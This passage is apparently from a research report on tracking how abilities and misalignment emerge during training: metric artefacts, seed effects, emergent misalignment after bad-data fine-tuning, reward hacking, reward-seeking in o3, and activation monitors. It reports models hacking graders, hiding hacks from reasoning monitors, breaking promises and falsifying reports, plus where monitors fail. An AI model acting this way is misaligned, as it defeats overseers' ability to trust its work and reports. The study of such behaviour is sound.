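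A harsh metric does not explain the two groups of runs. Zhao and colleagues rescored each problem by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, and the groups remained. They did find one abrupt change with size. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, though this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Fully training a language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued its training on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

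| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around or above 25% for all 80 |

Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to produce an answer in the required format. When MMLU data made up 10% of the mixture, the loss on the answers also formed separate groups (p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss formed only one. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model learned the format in every run on the same mixture.

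The split therefore mostly concerns format, so it reflects elicitation more than knowledge. Format might also explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, although their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format. Resetting two layers is a disturbance that ordinary pretraining doesn't have, so the experiment doesn't show how often such splits normally occur.

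In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues found groups of models that had learned different rules. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. With one mixture of data, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that only the correct rule handles. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

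All checkpoints from one run share a seed, so a jump between them cannot come from a difference in seed. A difference in seed can, however, make a new model's score jump relative to its predecessor's or to a forecast from smaller models. The seed can also affect when a jump occurs within a run and whether it occurs at all.

### Sudden gains and attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed this up over the course of training, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one task, the model had to finish repeating a sequence of numbers. In others, it had to continue a numbered list or work out which of two people a sentence referred to.

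Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Learning times varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart.

The researchers traced these gains to *attention heads*, the parts of the network that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. On the repetition task, one head changed from spreading its weight almost evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another began to pick out the token to copy. To test whether such changes caused the gain, the team inserted attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it, and changed nothing else.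 Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads restored most of the missing performance.

They also trained small networks on artificial tasks where the right attention pattern was known. In one task, each output bit depended on eight of 16 input bits. An ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased a network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. These effects were visible in the loss, so they did not depend on a pass-or-fail metric.

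This is the best evidence so far that some jumps happen inside the model, but it covers only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. The correct token's probability can also exaggerate a jump. If the token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise steadily from −6 to −2, 2 and 6 at four checkpoints, its probability goes from 0.2% to 12%, 88% and 99.8%. Different prompts for the same task produced gains at different times, which an average over a large test would smooth out.

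### Checking a suspected jump

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jump. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a model may gradually learn several parts of a skill and then combine them into a new mechanism, while a pass-or-fail score makes the change look even more sudden. A developer therefore needs more than one check. The five below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most.

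1. Rescore the answers with a continuous metric. If the number of wrong tokens falls steadily through the suspected jump, the metric produced it. If the new score jumps too, the metric is not the whole explanation. The developer should compare the new score with what guessing would earn, and plot probabilities as log-odds. For a propensity, sampling many answers to each prompt is better than taking only the most likely one.

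2. Inspect the questions that changed. An average can rise from 10% to 30% because every question became somewhat easier, or because 22% of the questions went from 10% to 100%. Several answers to each question will show which happened. The first pattern suggests general improvement, and the second suggests that the model learned something specific that those questions need, which may be only the answer format. Zhilin Zhao also recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, since a decline on one set can hide a rise on the other, and changing the prompts.

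3. Test the saved checkpoints in between. In the invented run, the rate of false reports was 7% at step 2,500 and 19% at step 3,000. If the checkpoints between them show a gradual rise, the change was fast but not sudden, and wide spacing between tests made it look like a step. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, it happened at least that quickly. Repeating this with the continuous metric guards against a jump that comes from the scoring rule.

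4. Repeat the training with other seeds, where that is affordable. The cheapest way is to restart from a checkpoint before the jump with the data in a new order. If the jump follows a particular batch of data to its new position, that data probably caused it. If the jump comes at a different time in each repeat, whatever data the model happened to see just before it is a less likely cause, and searching that data may turn up nothing. If only some repeats jump, the developer should report how many did, and not just the average score. A few repeats can easily mislead: if a quarter of runs would jump, three repeats would all miss it 42% of the time. Repeats from a shared checkpoint also vary less than completely new runs would.

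5. Look for a mechanism. The developer can switch off parts of the network to see whether the new behaviour disappears, or copy them into an earlier checkpoint to see whether it appears. If both work, the model itself has almost certainly changed. Choosing the parts on one set of prompts and testing them on another guards against a lucky match, and so does a comparison with randomly chosen parts. A failed search shows very little, because the mechanism may lie somewhere the developer didn't look, and nobody has yet shown that these methods work for complex behaviour in frontier models.

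### When the whole answer has to be right

A jump that disappears under a continuous metric can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a model that gets 99% of tokens right is much more useful than one that gets 90% right. Similarly, if an attack has five steps and the model's chance of completing each one rises from 60% to 80%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 8% to 33%. A developer would be making a serious mistake to dismiss that increase because the success rate per step had risen smoothly.

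The continuous metric is more useful for forecasting. A developer can extrapolate the accuracy per token or per step and calculate how often the whole task will succeed. Small forecast errors grow in this calculation. For a 20-token answer, a forecast of 0.98 per token implies a 67% success rate, and 0.99 implies 82%. Real errors also tend to cluster in the same answers, and when they do, more answers are entirely right than the calculation predicts. The developer should therefore check it against earlier checkpoints.

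The forecast should also allow for repeated attempts. If a user can recognise a correct answer and try ten times independently, a 12% success rate per attempt gives a 72% chance of at least one success. An alarm limit based on single attempts would be too high.

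## What repeated testing found during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on how bad behaviour develops during fine-tuning comes from emergent misalignment, which can follow either reward hacking or training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers can produce this effect in a short run on data they chose themselves, so it is practical to test every few steps and they know what caused the change.

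### How suddenly misalignment appears

The early open models with this fault were hard to study because a third of their answers were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced misaligned models that gave coherent answers 99% of the time and had as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They mostly used *LoRA*, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, was enough to cause misalignment.

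Because the adapter had so few parameters, the team could track them directly through training. They found a phase change, an abrupt shift during which the adapter learned the internal direction that produces misalignment. A harsh scoring rule can't have created this shift, because it happened in the parameters. But a rank-1 adapter has very little else to learn, so this is weak evidence that a whole model would change as abruptly.

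Training all of a model's parameters may change it faster than training adapters. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked internal changes in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With adapters, the changes built up over roughly 60 steps. When the researchers trained every parameter, the changes levelled off within 10 steps. Because they tested only every 10 steps, they could not tell whether these faster changes were gradual or sudden.

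The closest spacing in this group of studies was two steps. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with adapters on medical and mathematical data. Each dataset came in a clean, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version, which made six runs with 210 to 281 checkpoints each. An LLM judge scored every checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making things up) and for malicious behaviour. The runs on clean data stayed near zero, and the runs on bad data went as follows:

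| | Medical data | Mathematical data |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Rose from step 2, peaked around 95 | Rose above 60 |
| First sign of malicious behaviour | Steps 14–16 | Steps 160–186 |
| Malicious behaviour score | 31 (mild) and 47 (strong) by step 20 | Stayed below 0.75 |

Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints in the medical runs, and they recommend using hallucination as an early warning. At two steps per checkpoint, that lead would be 36 to 44 steps. But hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious behaviour at steps 14 to 16, a lead of only six or seven checkpoints. The longer figure must be based on something other than the first rise in each score. A developer who relied on it would expect about 40 steps of warning but might get only 12.

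The warning is also not very specific, because hallucination rose in the mathematical runs too and almost no malicious behaviour followed. Bad medical advice consists largely of false statements, so the hallucination score may partly measure how well the model has learned its training task. Park and colleagues suggest another reason why hallucination rose before malicious behaviour. Pretraining data is full of unverified claims, so a model only has to relax a constraint to make things up, but it has to undo its safety training to behave maliciously. They did not test this explanation, and they had one run for each version of the data.

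The order of events is still useful to know, but a developer could easily miss it. With a test every 50 steps, both scores would already have been high at the first test after a medical run began.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, a developer can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this gap in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and also repeated the original GPT-4o experiment. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and saved a checkpoint every four or five steps. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed it. It completed each opening three times, and an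 LLM judge rated the 720 completions from 0 to 10.

The copy trained on secure code is a control run, which is needed because any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the control.

By that standard, only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the table gives the last checkpoint without a significant difference and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

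| Model | Last safe step | Share of task skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill by the last safe checkpoint. The paper's description of misalignment as emerging late is true only relative to how much of the skill the models had learned. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after a fifth of its training steps. With the run length set in advance, a test at the halfway point would have come too late in three of the seven runs.

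A checkpoint counts as safe here if the test found no significant difference, and a test can miss a small one. Some checkpoints may also have been less safe than they looked. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its copy trained on secure code, which is reassuring. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version, so training had apparently done much of the damage before ordinary prompts could reveal it.

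Early stopping failed on different data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Stopping early could not preserve 90% of the skill in any of them. They attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless medical advice, unlike insecure code, is close to the topics covered by the misalignment test.

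A separate test, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness declined in 13 of the code runs, while misalignment appeared in seven. Early stopping could have prevented the decline in truthfulness in 11 of the 13 runs. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the beginning, in one case before the model had learned any of the task. Only five of the 15 affected runs showed both problems, so a developer who tracked one score to decide when to stop would often have missed the other problem.

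Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an online service may have no checkpoints to choose from. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein therefore cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, to 3% of the default. This change removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

### When reward hacking begins

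In the experiments so far, researchers supplied the bad examples, but a model can also produce them itself during reinforcement learning, through reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model some knowledge of reward hacks, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass without solving, taken from Anthropic's production environments. When the model began to hack, its scores also rose on misalignment tests unrelated to passing coding tasks.

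*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes that effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations, which included tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. It also lists three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable.

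The timing is convenient for developers because they could use a rise in the hacking rate to decide when to run slower and more expensive misalignment tests. They can look for hacking in the attempts the model already makes at its training tasks.

Outsiders could not check the result on Claude, so the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS in programming environments they built with three known weaknesses. When the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most training setups. When the models knew about the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to use them.

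Misalignment was much less consistent. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned answers on six tests. In the runs based on documents, one of those tests, which measures whether the model would frame a colleague, made up most of it:

| Run | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
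| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that little of the effect was broad. The 7-billion-parameter model looks twice as misaligned as the larger one on the overall score, but the two models don't clearly differ on the other five tests.

Golechha and colleagues also trained control models with the same reinforcement learning but without the weaknesses. Olmo 32B ended up significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had drifted slightly towards misalignment. In Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened at Anthropic. Comparing the final model only with the original would therefore have attributed to reward hacking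 part of an effect caused by training on documents about it.

The reproduction provides little evidence about timing, because the team published misalignment scores at every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking had peaked. So outside Anthropic there is good evidence that models learn to hack and some evidence that hacking leads to misalignment, but very little about whether the two begin together.

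In these runs, one Olmo 32B model learned to hack and later stopped, so a test only at the end of training would have missed the hacking. Some models also hacked without mentioning it in their written reasoning, where they appeared to work on the problem honestly. This happened more often under a strong *KL penalty*, a term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have missed many of these cases. These silent hacks led to less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect this might be because the hacks are closer to a memorised habit, but they have not tested that explanation.

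### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

A model can score well without exploiting any flaw in its grader (the automatic process that scores its work). If the grader rewards honest answers, a model that cares about honesty and one that cares about its score will behave the same way, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second disposition *reward-seeking*. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they distinguish it from reward hacking, since a model may hack out of narrow habit without seeking reward, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

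The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took a checkpoint and made two copies. One copy trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is the rate at which a copy uses a given style, the measure is

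gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the model had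 not simply become more responsive to anything it read about authorities.

The researchers repeated the procedure, replacing coding style with a more important choice between honesty and finishing the task at any cost. The documents now described a grader that rewards one and a leadership that demands the other. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job.

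| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test of whether the model would falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern, with a small gap early and a large one late. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when honesty was rewarded. A developer whose test made it obvious that honesty earns the reward could therefore have recorded an improvement while the model's honesty was becoming dependent on that reward.

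The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on tasks that involved a promise, but mixed on longer agentic tasks and on those with a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, which would widen the gap without any change in motive. They found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the result. As a further check, they measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a GPT-OSS model and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. All the evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run.

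The first published attempt to find the same growth elsewhere was a project for a training course, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026). In December, vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. All of Olmo 3's training phases after midtraining took about nine days, so its reinforcement learning was probably much shorter than o3's. The o3 team taught the false beliefs by changing all the model's parameters, while vigji trained adapters. The o3 team had also revised its documents and training recipe many times before they worked reliably, and it warns that a null result on a new model could reflect either a lack of reward-seeking or a poor setup. The Olmo result is therefore good evidence that the effect isn't easy to find in every model,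 but weaker evidence that Olmo 3 lacks it. The null result would be much stronger if the same method detected the effect in a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

Reinforcement learning seems to change how Olmo 3 reasons about being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model's outputs mention that it may be in an evaluation. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially in supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during training on preferred answers, and rose again in reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. If reward-seeking also needs a long run to develop, Olmo 3.1 would be the better model to test for it.

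### Cheaper signals between full tests

Fine-tuning 36 copies of every checkpoint takes far too much compute for routine use, and even ordinary misalignment tests need thousands of answers and a judge to score them. Developers therefore need a leading indicator that they can measure at every checkpoint with little compute.

Training loss is the cheapest and a poor choice. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, an alarm based on it missed 47% of the misaligned checkpoints. Their own method, trait-space monitoring, reads the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It has three steps:

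1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers give the model opposite instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety limits, and record its average activations under each. The difference between the averages is a direction that stands for one trait. They do this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
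2. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved along each direction. For a trait with direction d, the movement is (h_now − h_start) · d, where h is the average activation. The model doesn't have to write any answers.
3. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs converts the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. An alarm sounds if the prediction exceeds 6%.

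The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on datasets not used in calibration. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned. When seven random directions replaced the traits, the monitor missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

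However, the monitor usually gave no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behaviour crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is useful because each check takes few resources.

The error rates also depend on conditions close to those of the calibration runs:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same models, new datasets | 1.8% |
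| Harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports | 6.2% |
| All parameters trained instead of adapters | about 22% |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, no recalibration | 100% |
| The same model after recalibration | 16.4% |
| Calibration data with few dangerous examples | 68% |

Recalibration requires fine-tuning the new model on several datasets, some of them harmful, and running full behavioural tests on the checkpoints. That is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes the same model every week, but much less so for a one-off frontier run. The monitor failed to detect misalignment that was already present at the start, and recalibration did not restore a comparable balance between misses and false alarms. The method therefore suits a phase that begins from a well-tested checkpoint.

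The alarms would also be less reliable if dangerous checkpoints were rare. Almost half the checkpoints in the test were dangerous. If only 10 in every 1,000 were, a monitor with the same error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also raise about 20 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be real. That could still be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a full test.

Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the best evidence on internal signals comes from Anthropic's reports on its models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals differed between tasks that were easy to exploit and tasks that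 were not, and the difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations but less dependable. On a set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, while 39% to 42% of their final actions were aimed at the grader. A developer tracking only these two rates would have seen almost no change as the gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 points to 78.

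All these monitors detect a trait after training has begun to spread it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure the cause. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough.

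Pressure could be worth measuring because constant pressure can make a trait's rate appear to jump suddenly. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts show some trait, and training raises the trait's log-odds by 0.5 per checkpoint. The rate is 11% after five checkpoints, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen, although the pressure was the same from the first checkpoint.

Measuring it that early would be hard. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, only 10 would show the trait. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average reward of those 10 has a standard error of about 0.16, which could easily hide the advantage that makes the trait spread. Developers could collect more attempts or provoke the trait on purpose, but they would have to know which trait to look for. The framework is only days old and has so far been presented as a way to understand training and design better interventions, rather than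 as a warning system.

### From bad data to ordinary training

Training on deliberately bad data makes misalignment easy to find, so it provides little evidence of how often misalignment occurs. Park and colleagues saw malicious behaviour within 16 steps because the training data consistently pushed the model in one direction. An ordinary dataset with a few bad examples among many good ones might produce the same change much later, or never. Step numbers and lead times from these studies therefore shouldn't be used to set a testing schedule for a different kind of run.

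Turner and colleagues found misalignment in models with 0.5 billion parameters, so small size doesn't protect a model when its training data resembles the harm. For models fine-tuned on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment consistently only in open models above 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67), though that figure depends heavily on a few very large models. Even so, a developer who tested a new dataset on an 8-billion-parameter model and found no problem would have learned little about its effect on a model 50 times larger.

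Bad data is more useful for checking whether the tests work. A developer can fine-tune a copy of its own checkpoint on harmful examples and see whether the battery detects the change, and how soon. If the battery misses a deliberate fault, it will probably miss a subtler, accidental one. Catching the deliberate fault doesn't show that it would catch the subtler one, because the harmful fine-tuning in these studies produces models that readily give bad answers to plain questions. A model that behaves well whenever there are signs that it is being graded would still pass.

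The reinforcement-learning studies are closer to ordinary practice. Nobody trained o3 on bad examples, and Anthropic used its real training environments, although it supplied the knowledge of the hacks. Outsiders have had the most trouble reproducing these results. Open models differ from production models in size, length of reinforcement learning and variety of tasks. If the prediction about varied training is right, the difference in task variety alone could make reward-seeking rarer in open models. Developers with production runs could test this by repeating the o3 measurements on two or three of their own runs, ideally with different mixtures of tasks.

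## Telling a change in the model from a change in the test

A jump in a score curve may come from the test instead of the model. This can happen even if nobody edits the test, because the same questions can measure different things at different points in training.

### The same questions before and after fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained model often follows a question with more questions. A scoring program that looks for the letter of the right option may therefore mark the model wrong even when it learned the answer in pretraining. The score then jumps during supervised fine-tuning, although the model has learned little or nothing new about the subject.

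Developers can avoid this by scoring *answer probabilities*. They calculate how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, and mark the question correct if the right option is the most probable. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this works from the start of pretraining. It works less well later in training. A reasoning model gets no chance to work through the problem, and an assistant that would normally open with a sentence gives a low probability to the letter of every option, so their ranking means less.

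Scoring *generated text*, where the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer, is closer to how people use the finished model. But at early checkpoints, the score depends on whether the model can follow the answer format as well as on what it knows. The floor is also different. Guessing among four options scores 25% under probability scoring, while a model that never writes an answer the program can extract scores zero on generated text.

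Neither method suits the whole of training, so a developer needs to link their results by running both on the checkpoints just before and after each change of training phase.

| Checkpoint | Score by answer probability | Score by generated text | Readable replies | Correct among readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of midtraining | 62% | 30% | 48% | 63% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64% | 61% | 98% | 62% |
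| After reinforcement learning | 65% | 78% | 99% | 79% |

The generated-text score rose by 31 points in supervised fine-tuning and by 17 in reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the share of readable replies doubled while accuracy among them stayed the same, so nearly all of that rise came from format. In reinforcement learning, almost every reply was already readable, and the model got better at answering when it could reason in writing. Probability scoring doesn't detect that gain, so a flat probability score doesn't prove that a rise in the generated-text score comes only from format.

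This breakdown could be misleading because the 48% of replies that were readable may have been to the easier questions. To check, the developer can put a few worked examples in the midtraining checkpoint's prompt, or briefly fine-tune a copy of it on the reply format using unrelated questions. If either method raises the score to about 60%, the midtraining checkpoint already had the knowledge.

Examples that make a pretrained model act like an assistant don't make it a better baseline for propensities, because they also show it how an assistant should behave. A propensity curve should probably start at the first checkpoint that reliably follows instructions.

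### New software, prompts and tools

Over a run of several months, a team will fix bugs in its test software, rewrite prompts and find better ways to bring out the model's abilities. The control is to test an old checkpoint again under the new conditions. Suppose a developer does this for two checkpoints:

| | Old prompts and tools | New prompts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 40% | 46% |
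| Step 20,000 | 44% | 58% |

Without the extra tests, the developer would have seen only a rise from 40% to 58%. Training accounts for 4 points of that rise when measured with the old tools and 12 when measured with the new ones, because the later checkpoint makes better use of the new tools. The developer should report both figures, since neither is more correct than the other. The 58% matters most for judging how dangerous the later checkpoint is, since an attacker could use good tools too.

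OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations similarly separates claims about whether a model can plausibly do a task from claims about how models compare under equivalent conditions. It also calls for evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking and for refusals that obscure the result. Refusals are a particular problem in repeated testing because safety training can teach a model to decline hacking tasks, which lowers its hacking score even though it can hack as well as before. Counting refusals separately shows when this has happened, and testing a copy of the model trained not to refuse gives a better estimate of its ability.

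### Test questions in the training data

A model that has trained on the test questions can score well by recalling them. Web pages often discuss well-known benchmarks, and a new data mix may contain exercises adapted from them. The score then rises soon after the model trains on that data, just as it would if the model had gained a new ability.

A private set of questions of the same kind and difficulty serves as the control. Suppose that after a change in the data mix, a model's score rises from 55% to 70% on 500 public questions but only from 54% to 58% on 500 private ones. The public score has risen by 11 points more. If each rise has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the rises has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

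Some of those 11 points could still be real learning from very similar exercises. Rewording the public questions and changing their numbers helps separate learning from memorisation, because a model that has only memorised the answers will do worse on the new versions.

Developers who steer training by their test scores can also use the private set as the reserved test suggested earlier, provided nobody bases training decisions on its results.

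### Scores near the ceiling

On the logistic scale used earlier, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% to only 98%. A steadily improving capability therefore seems to slow down when the test has too few hard questions left, and a sudden gain in ability may change the score too little to notice. To check whether the slowdown comes from the model or the test, the developer can plot scores on easy and hard tasks separately. If scores on the hard tasks keep rising while those on the easy tasks stay at 100%, the slowdown comes from the test.

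METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had this problem for most of 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. In January, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks and accepted that this slightly changed what it was estimating. Even the revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

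By March, the time-horizon estimates had become very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimate of about five hours. By itself, the interval is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a 13-fold rise, though a direct comparison would be more precise because both models attempted the same tasks. Cotra also notes that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a human.

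In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Harder tasks leave more room to measure improvement, but a task on which every model scores zero can't rank the models any better than one on which they all score 100%, although it can still show when a model first succeeds.

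The units of a scale can also create a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

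Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and by one unit for every tenfold increase in length elsewhere. A model whose ability grows by a steady 0.2 units per checkpoint could then have time horizons of 1.3, 2, 30 and 48 minutes at four successive checkpoints. The jump from 2 to 30 minutes comes entirely from the scale. A developer who sees a similar jump should check whether the fitted ability jumped too.

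### When the judge changes

Open-ended tasks usually need a judge, and an LLM judge that runs on another company's servers can change without notice. A fall in the score could then mean either that the model got worse or that the judge changed. Li's study, cited earlier for its false-alarm rates, was mainly an attempt to tell these two causes apart.

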